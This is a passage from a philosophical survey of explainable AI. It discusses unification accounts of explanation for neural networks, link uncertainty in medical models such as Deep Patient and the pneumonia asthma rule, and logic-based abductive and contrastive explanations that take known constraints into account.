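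Erasmus and colleagues propose interpretation as the remedy, which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, someone might report only which pixels made the most difference for one patient, or replace an obscure variable v with the words "radiologically white tissue". They add that replacing one description with another needs some justification. For the white tissue, that would presumably mean experiments on the network and knowledge of how breast tissue looks on an X-ray. Background knowledge therefore matters much more in their account of interpretation than in their account of explanation.

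### Counting premises or counting patterns

Prasetya agrees that the thesis holds for all the accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues considered, but points out that they left out unification. Prasetya tests the density classifier against Kitcher's standard of few, stringent patterns with many conclusions:

1. One run of the network, from image to category, is an argument.
2. The statements that give the weights are premises, and they stay the same for every image.
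3. The inputs to the first layer are blanks, and the pixel values of a particular mammogram fill them.
4. The pattern is stringent, because only numbers that represent pixels may fill the blanks.
5. It needs a vast number of premises, and nobody has a smaller set of principles from which to derive the weights.
6. All its conclusions are about the density of breast tissue.
7. So the pattern does not unify, and the network's outputs have no unifying explanation.

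In the two-pixel classifier, the numbers 2, 1 and −1 belong to the premises, while p₁ and p₂ are the blanks. Three numbers are few enough that nobody would object. Prasetya accepts that any exact limit would be arbitrary, but thinks a network with 17 convolution layers clearly has too many. Joining all the weights with "and" into a single premise would only hide how many there are.

Step 5 is open to challenge because it is based on the number of premises, whereas Kitcher counts patterns. The classifier does well by Kitcher's measure, since all 8,677 of its test results come from repeated use of a single pattern.

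The pattern need not list the weights one by one either. It could contain a line such as "the table of weights in layer 1 is W₁" for each layer, with the tables as further blanks. The same short pattern would then cover every ResNet-18, whatever its weights or task. Filling the blanks still takes the 11 million numbers, but that need not make this the trick with "and", because Newtonian mechanics relies on the same arrangement. To derive the motion of a galaxy, an astronomer would need the masses and positions of billions of stars, and nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws fail to unify.

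A weight in the classifier is still more isolated from other knowledge than a star's mass is. The moon's mass, for example, helps explain both the tides and the paths of spacecraft, and astronomers can check it in several ways. A single weight from the 14th layer has no use outside this network, and nothing else in medicine or physics would lead anyone to expect its value. Prasetya's objection is more convincing as a complaint about this isolation than about the number of weights.

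Step 6 also depends on how one describes the pattern. Its range is narrow if it covers only the density classifier and much wider if it covers every ResNet-18, although every conclusion still has the form "this network gives this output for this image".

### Whether a less unified argument still explains

In a 2022 reply to Prasetya, Erasmus and Brunet concede that a long description of a network can make a set of argument patterns less unified. The derivation may then no longer belong to E(K), the set that best unifies accepted knowledge, but they hold that it is still an explanation.

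This relies on their loose reading of Kitcher, which is inconsistent with his requirement that an acceptable explanation belong to E(K). *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), a work on explainable AI, also interprets Kitcher as accepting only the best explanation available at a given time.

The looser reading also counts too many arguments as explanations, which is a worse problem than its poor fit with the text. A set of arguments that derives the heights of flagpoles from their shadows unifies people's beliefs to some degree, so those derivations would count as explanations again. Kitcher even mentions patterns so strict that only one argument fits them. If belonging to any set with a pattern were enough, every valid argument from accepted premises would be an explanation, including the one about hexed salt. The indefeasibility thesis would then be safe, but only because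 Kitcher's account would be reduced to the requirement of deduction. Erasmus and Brunet could avoid this by setting a minimum degree of unification, but then a sufficiently complicated derivation could fall below it, and the thesis would be false.

Requiring the best set still doesn't settle the matter in Prasetya's favour. Once the hospital has recorded the network's outputs, they belong to K along with everything else people accept. Without the derivation from the weights, no known pattern yields all of those outputs. Including it adds one pattern and thousands of conclusions. Kitcher doesn't specify how many extra conclusions justify an extra pattern, so his account doesn't clearly exclude the derivation and may well include it.

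Deriving an output from the classifier's weights and the pixels may explain why the classifier gave that output, but it can't explain why the classifier usually agrees with radiologists and a network with random weights doesn't. A ResNet-18 with random weights would be useless for sorting mammograms, yet each of its outputs would follow from its weights and the pixels in exactly the same way. The derivation also tells a patient nothing about her breast tissue, because it describes only the model.

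### Reused methods and shared architectures

Another reply from Erasmus and Brunet doesn't depend on less unified sets. They argue that unification is a property of theories and that nobody should look for it in a single explanation of a single output. AI may not yet have a unifying theory like Newton's or Darwin's, but researchers already use the same few tools on many different networks. Their examples are gradient descent, the usual way of training a network; architectures such as ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories; and the approximation of networks by decision trees.

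They are right that Kitcher judges whole sets of arguments. But he does so to decide which individual arguments explain, so moving to theories doesn't exempt the individual derivation from his test. It also matters whether researchers are reusing an argument or only a procedure. Hospitals use the same kind of X-ray machine to diagnose broken wrists and pneumonia, but that doesn't give the two conditions a common explanation.

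In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) examined the excitement about transformers, an architecture that engineers developed for translation and then applied to images, speech and proteins. They asked whether a single successful architecture can explain in the way the kinetic theory does in Friedman's example, and considered three things it might explain.

They considered the supposed likeness between AI systems and human intelligence, but rejected it because the networks in use differ too much from brains and because engineers choose designs that work over designs that resemble biology. They also considered inductive bias, a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another from limited data. They found this promising, but judged that theorists could not yet say what the biases were, even for simple networks trained in the usual way.

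The density classifier's architecture gives it a modest bias. Because a convolution layer slides the same grid across the whole image, it responds to a patch of white tissue in much the same way wherever the patch appears. This is true whatever the weights are, and for photographs of dogs as well as mammograms. A shared architecture can therefore explain a tendency common to many networks, but not why one mammogram was classified as dense and another as fatty, since the same architecture with other weights would have sorted them differently.

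The remaining candidate in Fishman and Hancox-Li was success across many tasks. A model that handles many tasks might use a few general mechanisms for all of them, or it might amount to many separate models combined. An account of one task would help to explain the others only if the mechanisms were shared, and they thought it unclear which description was closer to the truth. The same uncertainty applies to two networks that share the ResNet-18 design. If the mammogram network and the dog network used the same edge detectors, one account could cover both, but somebody would have to look inside them to find out. Researchers have found one form of computation in many separately trained networks that do modular arithmetic, which is a much smaller task.

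Gradient descent is a better candidate for an argument pattern, because it could supply what Prasetya said was missing, a smaller set of principles behind the weights. At each step of training, the program changes every weight by the same rule:

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The slope measures how much the error on the current training images would grow if the weight increased slightly, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. The final weights follow from repeating this line many times, given the starting weights, the training images with their categories, and the order in which the program used them.

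Such a derivation would contain at least as many numbers as the derivation from the final weights. The 41,479 training mammograms would contain about 2.7 billion pixel values even if each image were only 256 pixels wide and 256 high. But these values record real breasts, and the categories record radiologists' conclusions about them, so they connect the weights to facts that people accept for other reasons. The derivation also distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which the derivation from the final weights could not do.

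The only way to follow this argument is to run the training again, and a rerun doesn't show which properties of the images shaped the result. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, doubt that explanations of training will carry over easily from one case to the next. They argue that generalisations in biology often hold only under particular outside conditions, so biologists have narrower laws and more argument patterns than physicists. For a network, the training data are such an outside condition. In one experiment they cite, researchers imperceptibly altered a single training image, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

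Stein and Raidl conclude that how far training data limit unifying explanations of learning is an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to check whether an explanation of some event in training still holds when the data or their order change. Stein and Raidl know of no study that has done this, although many check whether a network's accuracy survives such changes. Until researchers do it, their use of gradient descent everywhere shows that they share a method of building networks, but not whether they share an explanation of what the networks learn.

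Decision trees are the weakest of the three examples. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, and researchers can train one to imitate a network. The training procedure is the same each time, but a tree that imitates the density classifier has nothing in common with one that imitates a loan-scoring network. Trees that imitate useful networks also tend to be very large, as Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge. Unless the tree matches the network perfectly, the premise "the network gives the same answer as the tree" is false for some images. Kitcher requires every premise to belong to K, so an argument from such a tree isn't a candidate for the explanatory store.

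### Páez's objection to borrowing accounts of explanation

The philosopher Andrés Páez thinks the whole dispute starts from a mistake. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that accounts of scientific explanation don't fit neural networks, and that people should speak of "understandable AI" instead of "explainable AI". Every output trivially has an explanation if the word means whatever in fact produced the output, but Páez holds that for complex networks there often isn't one if it means a true text that somebody can write down.

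Much of the argument concerns laws. Hempel insisted that a law must be general, and that joining statements about particular things together doesn't produce one. A description of a trained network is a long list of such statements, giving the value each weight happens to have. Páez thinks this alone rebuts Erasmus and colleagues.

It does refute the claim that the weights are laws, but the derivation can still work without that claim. The mass of a ball isn't a law either, and physicists treat it as a particular fact when they explain how the ball moves. The weights can be treated as particular facts too, along with the pixel values. The general premises are then the rules of arithmetic and the principles by which a computer carries out a program, and both are well connected to other knowledge.

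Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights. Many different settings of a network's weights produce equally accurate predictions, so even a very large training set can't determine which setting is in use. This is true, but engineers can read the weights from the file in which the program stores them, without inferring them from the training set. The objection is serious for patients and for any hospital that can only send images to a company's server, because they would have to take the company's word for the premises.

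Páez says little about the unification dispute, setting it aside on the grounds that Erasmus and Brunet's argument depends on their defence of Hempel's model. Their claim that complicated derivations still explain does depend on that defence, but their point about shared methods could hold even if Hempel's model didn't apply to networks.

Páez proposes a practical test in place of explanation. People understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for example to predict what it would do with a different input. A simplified model of the network can help them do this even though it is strictly false, provided it is true enough for their purposes. Researchers can measure how well people do this, and the results are sometimes disappointing. In a study that Páez cites, maps of the pixels that had most influenced an image classifier gave people very little help in predicting its output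 for new images. Erasmus and colleagues had hoped that such maps would make an explanation understandable "by visual inspection".

Predicting outputs is not enough, though. Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, so a decision tree that used only the patient's age would predict many of the density classifier's outputs. Páez could reply that a simplified model must also be "causal enough", and that scientists should demand more causal detail than other users. But the simplified model would then have to represent correctly at least some of what the network responds to. The age tree does not, because the network receives only the image, not the patient's age.

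## Medical predictors and the need for outside evidence

The breast-density classifier's label means something to a patient only because of what radiologists know about dense tissue, and none of that knowledge comes from the network's weights. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that this kind of outside knowledge is the main condition for learning about the world from a model.

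Sullivan argues that understanding is limited mainly by link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A complicated model with good evidence for this connection can therefore help people understand more than a transparent model with none. She disagrees with the many philosophers who think simple models give people more understanding than complicated ones, a view which suggests that scientists who switch to neural networks are giving up understanding for accuracy.

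### A checkerboard and three neural networks

Sullivan begins with a simple model. In 1971 Thomas Schelling used two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, with empty squares as vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, so a coin with eight neighbours moves only if at least six are of the other kind. Each move changes the neighbourhood for other coins, which may then move too. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

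Schelling asked whether segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. His model showed that it could. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it identifies something that could cause the phenomenon, whereas a how-actually explanation identifies what did cause it. Explaining why a real city is segregated requires evidence that people there moved because of the preferences assumed in the model. Nobody had such evidence in 1971, and tests in the early 1990s supplied only a limited amount. If those tests had shown that institutional racism caused all real segregation, Schelling's model would have explained none of it.

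People can learn from Schelling's checkerboard model without following any particular coin or knowing what language a computer version uses. Sullivan compares this to a climate model that needs factorials (7! is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The climate scientist need not know which of several ways the programmer chose to calculate them. But Sullivan says Schelling's model would explain nothing if all anyone knew was that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out. She thinks engineers know more than that about neural networks, because they know how they trained and tested the networks and can check roughly which parts of an input matter.

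Sullivan then compares three networks. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained the first, Deep Patient, on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on 76,214 patients, each of whom had at least ten records from 1980 to 2013 and a new diagnosis in 2014. Deep Patient improved accuracy by 15%, and it could even predict schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to anticipate. One of its developers, Joel Dudley, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

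Deep Patient's developers used some medical knowledge to build it. For example, they left out HIV because behaviour plays a large part in it. But nobody knew why the patterns the network found went with particular diseases, and some of the patterns may have had little to do with disease. The network did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests on a patient's record is a poor predictor of it. If they were right, the network's success with other diseases depended partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests.

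Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient provides how-possibly explanations and hypotheses that researchers could test in clinical trials or by following patients for years. In *Exploration Before Representation*, Motesharei (2026) similarly argues that scientists often use such models mainly to explore, and postpone the question of how well the models represent anything.

The second network, from 2017, distinguishes melanoma from healthy moles in photographs at least as accurately as dermatologists do. Its weights are as hard to interpret as Deep Patient's. But dermatologists already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, and they rely on appearance when deciding which moles to biopsy. Sullivan therefore thinks this network can help a doctor explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy, provided the patient has white skin, like most of the people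 in the training images.

The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified the gay man 91% of the time. For women, its accuracy was 83%. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Other evidence also counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

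All three networks are about equally opaque, so Sullivan attributes the differences in what people can learn from them to the evidence linking each network to the phenomenon it models. Räz and Beisbart (2022) point out in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that the comparison may show that these links matter without showing that opacity doesn't. Networks with about the same opacity can't show what difference opacity makes.

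### Whether people need to understand the model as well

Räz and Beisbart reject the comparison with factorials. Anyone can say in one line what a factorial is, so hiding the details of the calculation does no harm, but nobody can say in one line what a network computes when it recognises handwritten digits. Even with only 28 × 28 pixels per image, each black or white, there are about 10²³⁶ possible images, and people have labelled only some tens of thousands. Schelling's rule, on the other hand, fits in a sentence and describes the familiar behaviour of people who move when their group is heavily outnumbered.

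Sullivan puts some trust in saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output. They can show, for instance, that a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Räz and Beisbart reply that each map applies only to one image and others very close to it. They also cite tests from 2018 in which some widely used methods produced similar maps even after researchers scrambled the network's weights. A map that looks right is therefore weak evidence that the network is working properly.

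They also doubt that Deep Patient offers how-possibly explanations of disease. Its success shows only that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records. Schelling's coins at least suggest a possible cause of segregation, but Deep Patient doesn't suggest one for schizophrenia.

Räz and Beisbart base their main argument on the lack of an explanation for why networks do well on new cases. In a well-known 2017 experiment, researchers randomly shuffled the labels on training images, and networks memorised them. Existing theory could not explain why the same kind of network finds real patterns when the labels are correct. Räz and Beisbart argue that without such an explanation, a network may be succeeding for reasons unrelated to what produces the phenomenon. They accept that networks can suggest hypotheses and add to what people know about a subject. But they argue that people need to understand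 a network better before they can use it to explain why something actually happens, and they think that understanding the network and establishing its link to the phenomenon are partly the same task.

Dermatologists' knowledge can support the melanoma network's answers only if the network responds to a feature of the photographs that is a sign of cancer. Dermatologists know a lot about irregular borders and uneven colour, but this knowledge would not support the answers if the network responded instead to ink marks that doctors had drawn beside suspicious moles. In Beisbart's terms, users who can't tell which features the network responds to have no explanation to draw inferences with.

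Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, distinguish two ways the link between a model and a phenomenon can fail. An empirical failure means that the evidence does not support the link. A representational failure means that the data or the model represents something other than what the user wants to understand. They also think that studying a network's inner layers can improve understanding of the phenomenon. They agree with Sullivan that some details of a model matter no more than the colour of the ink on a map, but they think others do matter, like the connections between the places on it.

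Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that a subway map certainly needs the right connections, but that whether any detail matters depends on what someone wants to understand. The language a program is written in is irrelevant to understanding a patient's disease, but it may help explain why the program crashes when a hospital uses it.

Shech and Tamir also suggest that such a model helps people understand how the features in its data are related, so nobody should expect it to provide causes as well. Sullivan thinks this is too narrow, because scientists use relations in data to understand the world. In her view, the model suggests an explanation, which then needs outside evidence. She allows that knowing which features a model relies on can help researchers decide what evidence to look for. This brings her much closer to Räz and Beisbart, although she still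 thinks engineers generally know enough about a model's main decision points.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions whether link uncertainty is the right name for what is missing. Sullivan compares machine learning models to toy models such as Schelling's, a comparison that later became central to Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?*. But Schelling proposed a possible mechanism without data, whereas Deep Patient's developers had a great deal of data and no mechanism to explain it. Jensen calls their problem mechanism uncertainty, which means that a network has found that one thing carries information about another, but nobody knows which causes connect them. Jensen therefore classes such networks as phenomenological models, which capture a pattern in observations without giving its causes. The Boyle–Charles law was a model of this kind until the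 kinetic theory explained it.

In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) also compare machine learning models with phenomenological models. They argue that people build machine learning models mostly without theories of the subject matter. The decision to exclude HIV from Deep Patient is a small exception.

Jensen and Sullivan disagree partly about wording, since Sullivan already held that a model needs evidence about causes to explain why something actually happens. But Jensen's term is more helpful to a researcher deciding what to look for. Collecting more records of the same kind may show beyond doubt that a pattern is real without helping to identify its cause.

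### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped that hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for people who don't need to be in the hospital.

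Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, if you picked one patient who had died and one who had survived, there was an 86% chance that the network would give the higher risk to the one who had died. The figure was 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results.

Another program was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was surprising because doctors consider asthma a serious danger for people with pneumonia.

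Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the doctors about the rule. They said it was probably a true pattern in the data. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and tend to seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

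The rule was therefore true of past patients, but it was dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. A hospital that followed it might have sent home asthma patients, who had been surviving because hospitals admitted them.

The records alone could not have revealed the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that every asthma patient went to intensive care and 8 in 100 died, compared with 11 in 100 of the other patients. Perhaps asthma somehow protects people, and only about 8 in 100 would die at home too. Or perhaps 20 in 100 would die at home, and intensive care reduces that to 8. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and accurate predictions for new patients who receive the same care would not help us choose between them. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this problem is typical of the settings where machine learning works best. Many incompatible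 mechanisms produce nearly the same data, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent story is enough to identify the right mechanism.

The doctors could choose between the two accounts because they knew how hospitals treated people with asthma. This knowledge supported the pattern as a fact about past patients, but it also showed that the model would be a poor guide to admissions. The case raises a problem for two readings of the background-knowledge condition. Under reading 2, a reviewer who only checked the rule against medical theory might have dismissed it as an error and never discovered the effect of treatment. Reading 3 requires outside evidence that supports the pattern. Records from other hospitals that treated asthma patients the same way would have met this requirement, but the reviewer might then have approved the rule for admissions. Outside evidence has to concern the user's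 question, which here was what would happen to patients without intensive care.

Sullivan says the model found a real empirical link but did not represent what the researchers were interested in. Jensen's term fits too, because the doctors supplied a mechanism. The link was also fragile, whereas Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires stable principles that connect a model to its target. The asthma pattern would last only as long as hospitals kept giving these patients special care, and using the model to decide admissions could have ended the pattern.

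The doctors already had the relevant knowledge but applied it only when they saw the rule. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the network might have classed them as low risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

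Someone could have checked how asthma affected the predictions without reading the network's weights, by entering each patient twice, once with asthma and once without. But that person would first have had to suspect that asthma mattered. One set of records from the project contained 46 facts about each patient, which makes 1,035 possible pairs, and some patterns may involve more than two facts. So Räz and Beisbart are right that users need to know something about the model, though in this case they only needed to know which patterns it had learned, not how it computed them.

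Caruana and colleagues later returned to those records, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a model of this form:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₇(age, breathing rate) + …

The computer fits each f to the data as a graph that doctors can inspect. For example, the graph for age subtracts about 0.25 from the score of a patient under 50 and adds about 0.35 for a patient over 85. The model has 46 graphs for single facts and ten for pairs of facts. It ranked patients slightly more accurately than logistic regression (86% against 84%).

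Some of the graphs fit medical knowledge. For example, the risk was higher for patients with a lot of urea nitrogen in their blood, which can be a sign of kidney damage or heart failure. Other graphs looked suspicious. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the rule-based program had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before changing the graphs. Until someone investigates, this is only a how-possibly explanation. The explanation for asthma is much stronger because doctors knew how hospitals treated those patients.

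Caruana (2022) also advises suspicion when a graph jumps at a round number, because the cause is nearly always human behaviour or policy. Caruana recommends keeping asthma in the data and editing what the model has learned, rather than deleting asthma. If it were deleted, related facts such as wheezing could presumably carry the same pattern in a form that is harder to recognise.

### Whose knowledge counts

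As Caruana points out, the unedited model would suit an insurance company. To decide how much money to set aside, an insurer needs to know how many asthma patients will survive with the care they actually receive, and the asthma rule makes that forecast more accurate. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a model as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for a particular purpose. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is explainable without specifying the audience and the purpose.

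Nyrup and Robinson imagine a program that predicts traffic jams at a junction from a few pixels in camera images. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, nobody can relate them to what is known about traffic. If the pixels show the turn-off onto a road that leads to the junction, engineers can see why the prediction works and judge whether roadworks will make it unreliable. If the pixels show a car park in another part of the city, everyone knows what they depict but not why cars there should matter. Nyrup and Robinson say that the scattered pixels lack a semantic mapping, meaning a translation into terms people already use, whereas people lack domain knowledge in the car park case.

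As in the car park example, the engineers could read the asthma rule but at first didn't know enough about hospital care to explain it. Familiar concepts, as in reading 4, were enough to raise the right question, but answering it required the doctors' knowledge.

Nyrup and Robinson's main example is a model from a military hospital in Beijing that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. It was right for 88% of patients from outside the original data, and its predictions could influence decisions about life support. The model is easy to read because it is a weighted sum of nine inputs. Some are clinical facts such as the patient's age, and the others measure activity in known brain areas or the connections between them.

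A neuroscientist can easily compare these inputs with the findings of other studies, so Nyrup and Robinson consider the model highly explainable for research. They judge it less explainable to a doctor who is deciding whether to use it at a hospital with different patients. One of its main inputs is the activity of a brain network. This activity also varies with childhood poverty, depression and antidepressant use, and neuroscientists disagree about what it means. Without knowing more about this activity, the doctor can't tell whether the model will work as well on the new patients.

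A doctor treating one patient may also have to weigh the model's prediction against other evidence. Suppose the model predicts no recovery, but a blood test finds an enzyme that usually goes with recovery. To weigh the two results, the doctor has to know whether they are independent. If the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model measures, the blood test adds little. Even a perfectly transparent model could leave this question open, because answering it requires knowledge about the brain.

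Some users need much less. Nyrup and Robinson cite a study of a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors weren't interested in having it identify the cause, since the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had tested it, and which decisions it was meant to support. Researchers may be better off with a model that doesn't fully fit existing knowledge, because they hope to find something new. But Nyrup and Robinson recommend relying more on accepted knowledge when patients' health is at stake.

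Nyrup and Robinson think an explanation needs a link to background knowledge only when its purpose requires one. They accept that this view has an odd consequence. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an account of the positions of the stars would be a good explanation. They reply that people rarely have only that purpose, and that medical ethics normally requires doctors to give truthful information about the basis for their decisions.

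This is a good reason not to tell the relatives about the stars, but it makes truth only one purpose among others. The astrological account connects the prediction to things the relatives already believe, but it is still false, because the model never received any information about the stars. The audience and purpose can determine which facts about a model are worth explaining, but not what the model computes.

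## Rule-based explanations that take known facts into account

If engineers can write a model's behaviour as a logical formula, a program called a solver can check whether the facts in an explanation guarantee the prediction. Researchers mostly do this with tabular data, where each row is a person and each column, or feature, records one fact about them.

### Guaranteeing a prediction and changing it

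An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that, if changed, can alter the prediction. A set is minimal if every feature in it is needed, so one prediction can have several explanations of each kind, with different lengths.

Let v be the row to explain, M(x) the model's output for any row x, and c its output for v. A set of features A is an abductive explanation if it is a smallest set for which this holds:

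for every row x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in A, then M(x) = c

A set B is a contrastive explanation if it is a smallest set for which this holds:

for some row x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside B, and M(x) ≠ c

Researchers often use the Adult dataset to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. It has one column for marital status and another for a person's relationship to their household. A model could predict a high income for anyone listed as both "married" and "husband", and a low income for everyone else. For a married husband, the only abductive explanation would consist of both facts. There would be two contrastive explanations, since changing either value would change the prediction.

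These definitions cover every row that anyone could write down, including a husband who has never married. To exclude such rows, let φ(x) mean that row x agrees with the known facts. The two conditions become:

for every row x: if φ(x), and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in A, then M(x) = c

for some row x: φ(x), and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside B, and M(x) ≠ c

Suppose the only known fact is that every husband is married. "Husband" alone then guarantees the prediction, and the condition about marital status is redundant, because every possible row with "husband" also has "married". Changing only the man's marital status no longer counts as a contrastive explanation, because it would produce an unmarried husband.

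Known facts tend to make contrastive explanations longer. A second, hypothetical model predicts a high income for husbands and ignores marital status. If every combination of values were possible, changing a never-married man's relationship column to "husband" would be enough to get a high-income prediction. Because husbands are married, his marital status has to change too. *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (2025) describes the same pair of changes in the Adult data and treats the new marital status as a causal effect of becoming a husband. But being a husband doesn't cause a man to be married, since "husband" means a married man.

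*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) defined abductive explanations that take known facts into account. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "the patient took A and not B" can be shortened to "the patient took A". *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to contrastive explanations and more kinds of model, and used a computer to find the facts. It also proved that a link described in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) still holds when known facts exclude some rows: every abductive explanation of a prediction shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of it. Programs can therefore use each kind of explanation to search for the other.

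### Finding the facts in the data

To find the facts, Yu and colleagues removed the column that the model had to predict. They then treated each remaining feature in turn as the target and used a solver to list short if-then rules that had no exceptions in the training data. One such rule might be "if the relationship is wife, then the status is married". With rules limited to five conditions, counting the conclusion, they found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset. The rules were right about 99% of the time on held-out data.

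They used 24 public datasets and divided the numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions. They trained three models on each version: a decision list (a series of if-then rules where the first rule that applies decides), a set of boosted trees (small decision trees whose scores are added up) and a neural network with two-valued weights. The table gives average results without and with the mined rules. The lengths are for the shortest explanations on the Adult data, and the times are averages over all the datasets.

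| Model | Features, abductive | Features, contrastive | Milliseconds, abductive | Milliseconds, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 | 80 → 82 | 97 → 151 |
| Neural network | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 | 196 → 152 | 179 → 199 |

The abductive explanations shrank by about half, though computing them was no faster for boosted trees. The reduction was much smaller on some other data, such as a set of lending records, where the average length for boosted trees fell only from 1.99 features to 1.80. The contrastive explanations grew because many of the single changes that had altered a prediction would have produced descriptions of people that violate the rules.

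Yu and colleagues also used the rules to check three popular explainers that offer no logical guarantee. LIME and SHAP give each feature a weight, and Anchor looks for a short rule that usually leads to the same prediction. The researchers tested whether the features each method identified as supporting a prediction were enough to guarantee it. For the neural networks, SHAP's features were enough 59% of the time without the mined rules and 95% with them. Anchor's rate rose from 7% to 70%, and LIME's from 8% to 48%.

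The scores rose because the solver stopped counting failures that involved impossible people, such as a husband who has never married, and not because the explainers had improved. Excluding these cases makes the test fairer to SHAP and the other explainers if the rules are true, but if a rule is false, the solver also excludes real failures and the score is too high. An explanation that passes isn't necessarily good, because a long list of features passes more easily than a short one, and most of the explanations that passed were much longer than necessary.

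Since then, some researchers have continued to learn constraints from data, while others have asked people to supply them. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) describes a program that learns how features depend on one another and proposes only changes consistent with those dependencies. In *FCx* (2026), people specify the constraints, for example that a person's age can't decrease. This constraint is about changes, so φ(x) can't express it. A 30-year-old is possible, but a 40-year-old can't become 30.

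*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users write their own constraints and ask about cases they have only partly described. In one example, a decision tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room's temperature and the warmth a heater adds. A user who specifies only that the room is at −10°C learns that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. For models other than decision trees, the program analyzes a tree that imitates the model, so its answers are only as reliable as the imitation.

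### Explanations that cite what the model ignores

Known facts can also make an explanation misleading. The second model above never uses marital status. Yet if husbands are always married, "never married" rules out being a husband and so guarantees the model's prediction of a low income. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives an abstract example with this structure and calls such explanations superfluous.

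Yu and colleagues give an even stranger example in abstract form. It could describe a bank that approves anyone with at least two of three things: a job, savings and a guarantor. Suppose we know that every applicant without a guarantor has both a job and savings. Then "has no guarantor" is enough to ensure approval, so it is a complete abductive explanation, even though having a guarantor could only help an applicant.

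Gorji and Rubin found a similar case in noughts and crosses. They trained a decision tree to judge from the final board whether X had won, and looked for explanations of its output for a board with three Xs in the top row and an O in each bottom corner. There were 8 abductive explanations at first, and 46 once they added the rule that X starts and the players take turns. One of the 46 includes no Xs, only an O in the bottom right corner and three empty squares: the centre, the middle right and the bottom middle. Every line through that corner includes an empty square, and O has had at most three turns, one of them used on the corner, so O can't have completed a line. The game can't be a draw either, because the board isn't full, so X must have won.

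All these explanations guarantee the prediction, but they don't describe how the model reached it, so they aren't faithful in the sense used for networks. Gorji and Rubin accept this by design, since they require two models that agree on every possible row to have the same explanations, even if the models treat impossible rows differently.

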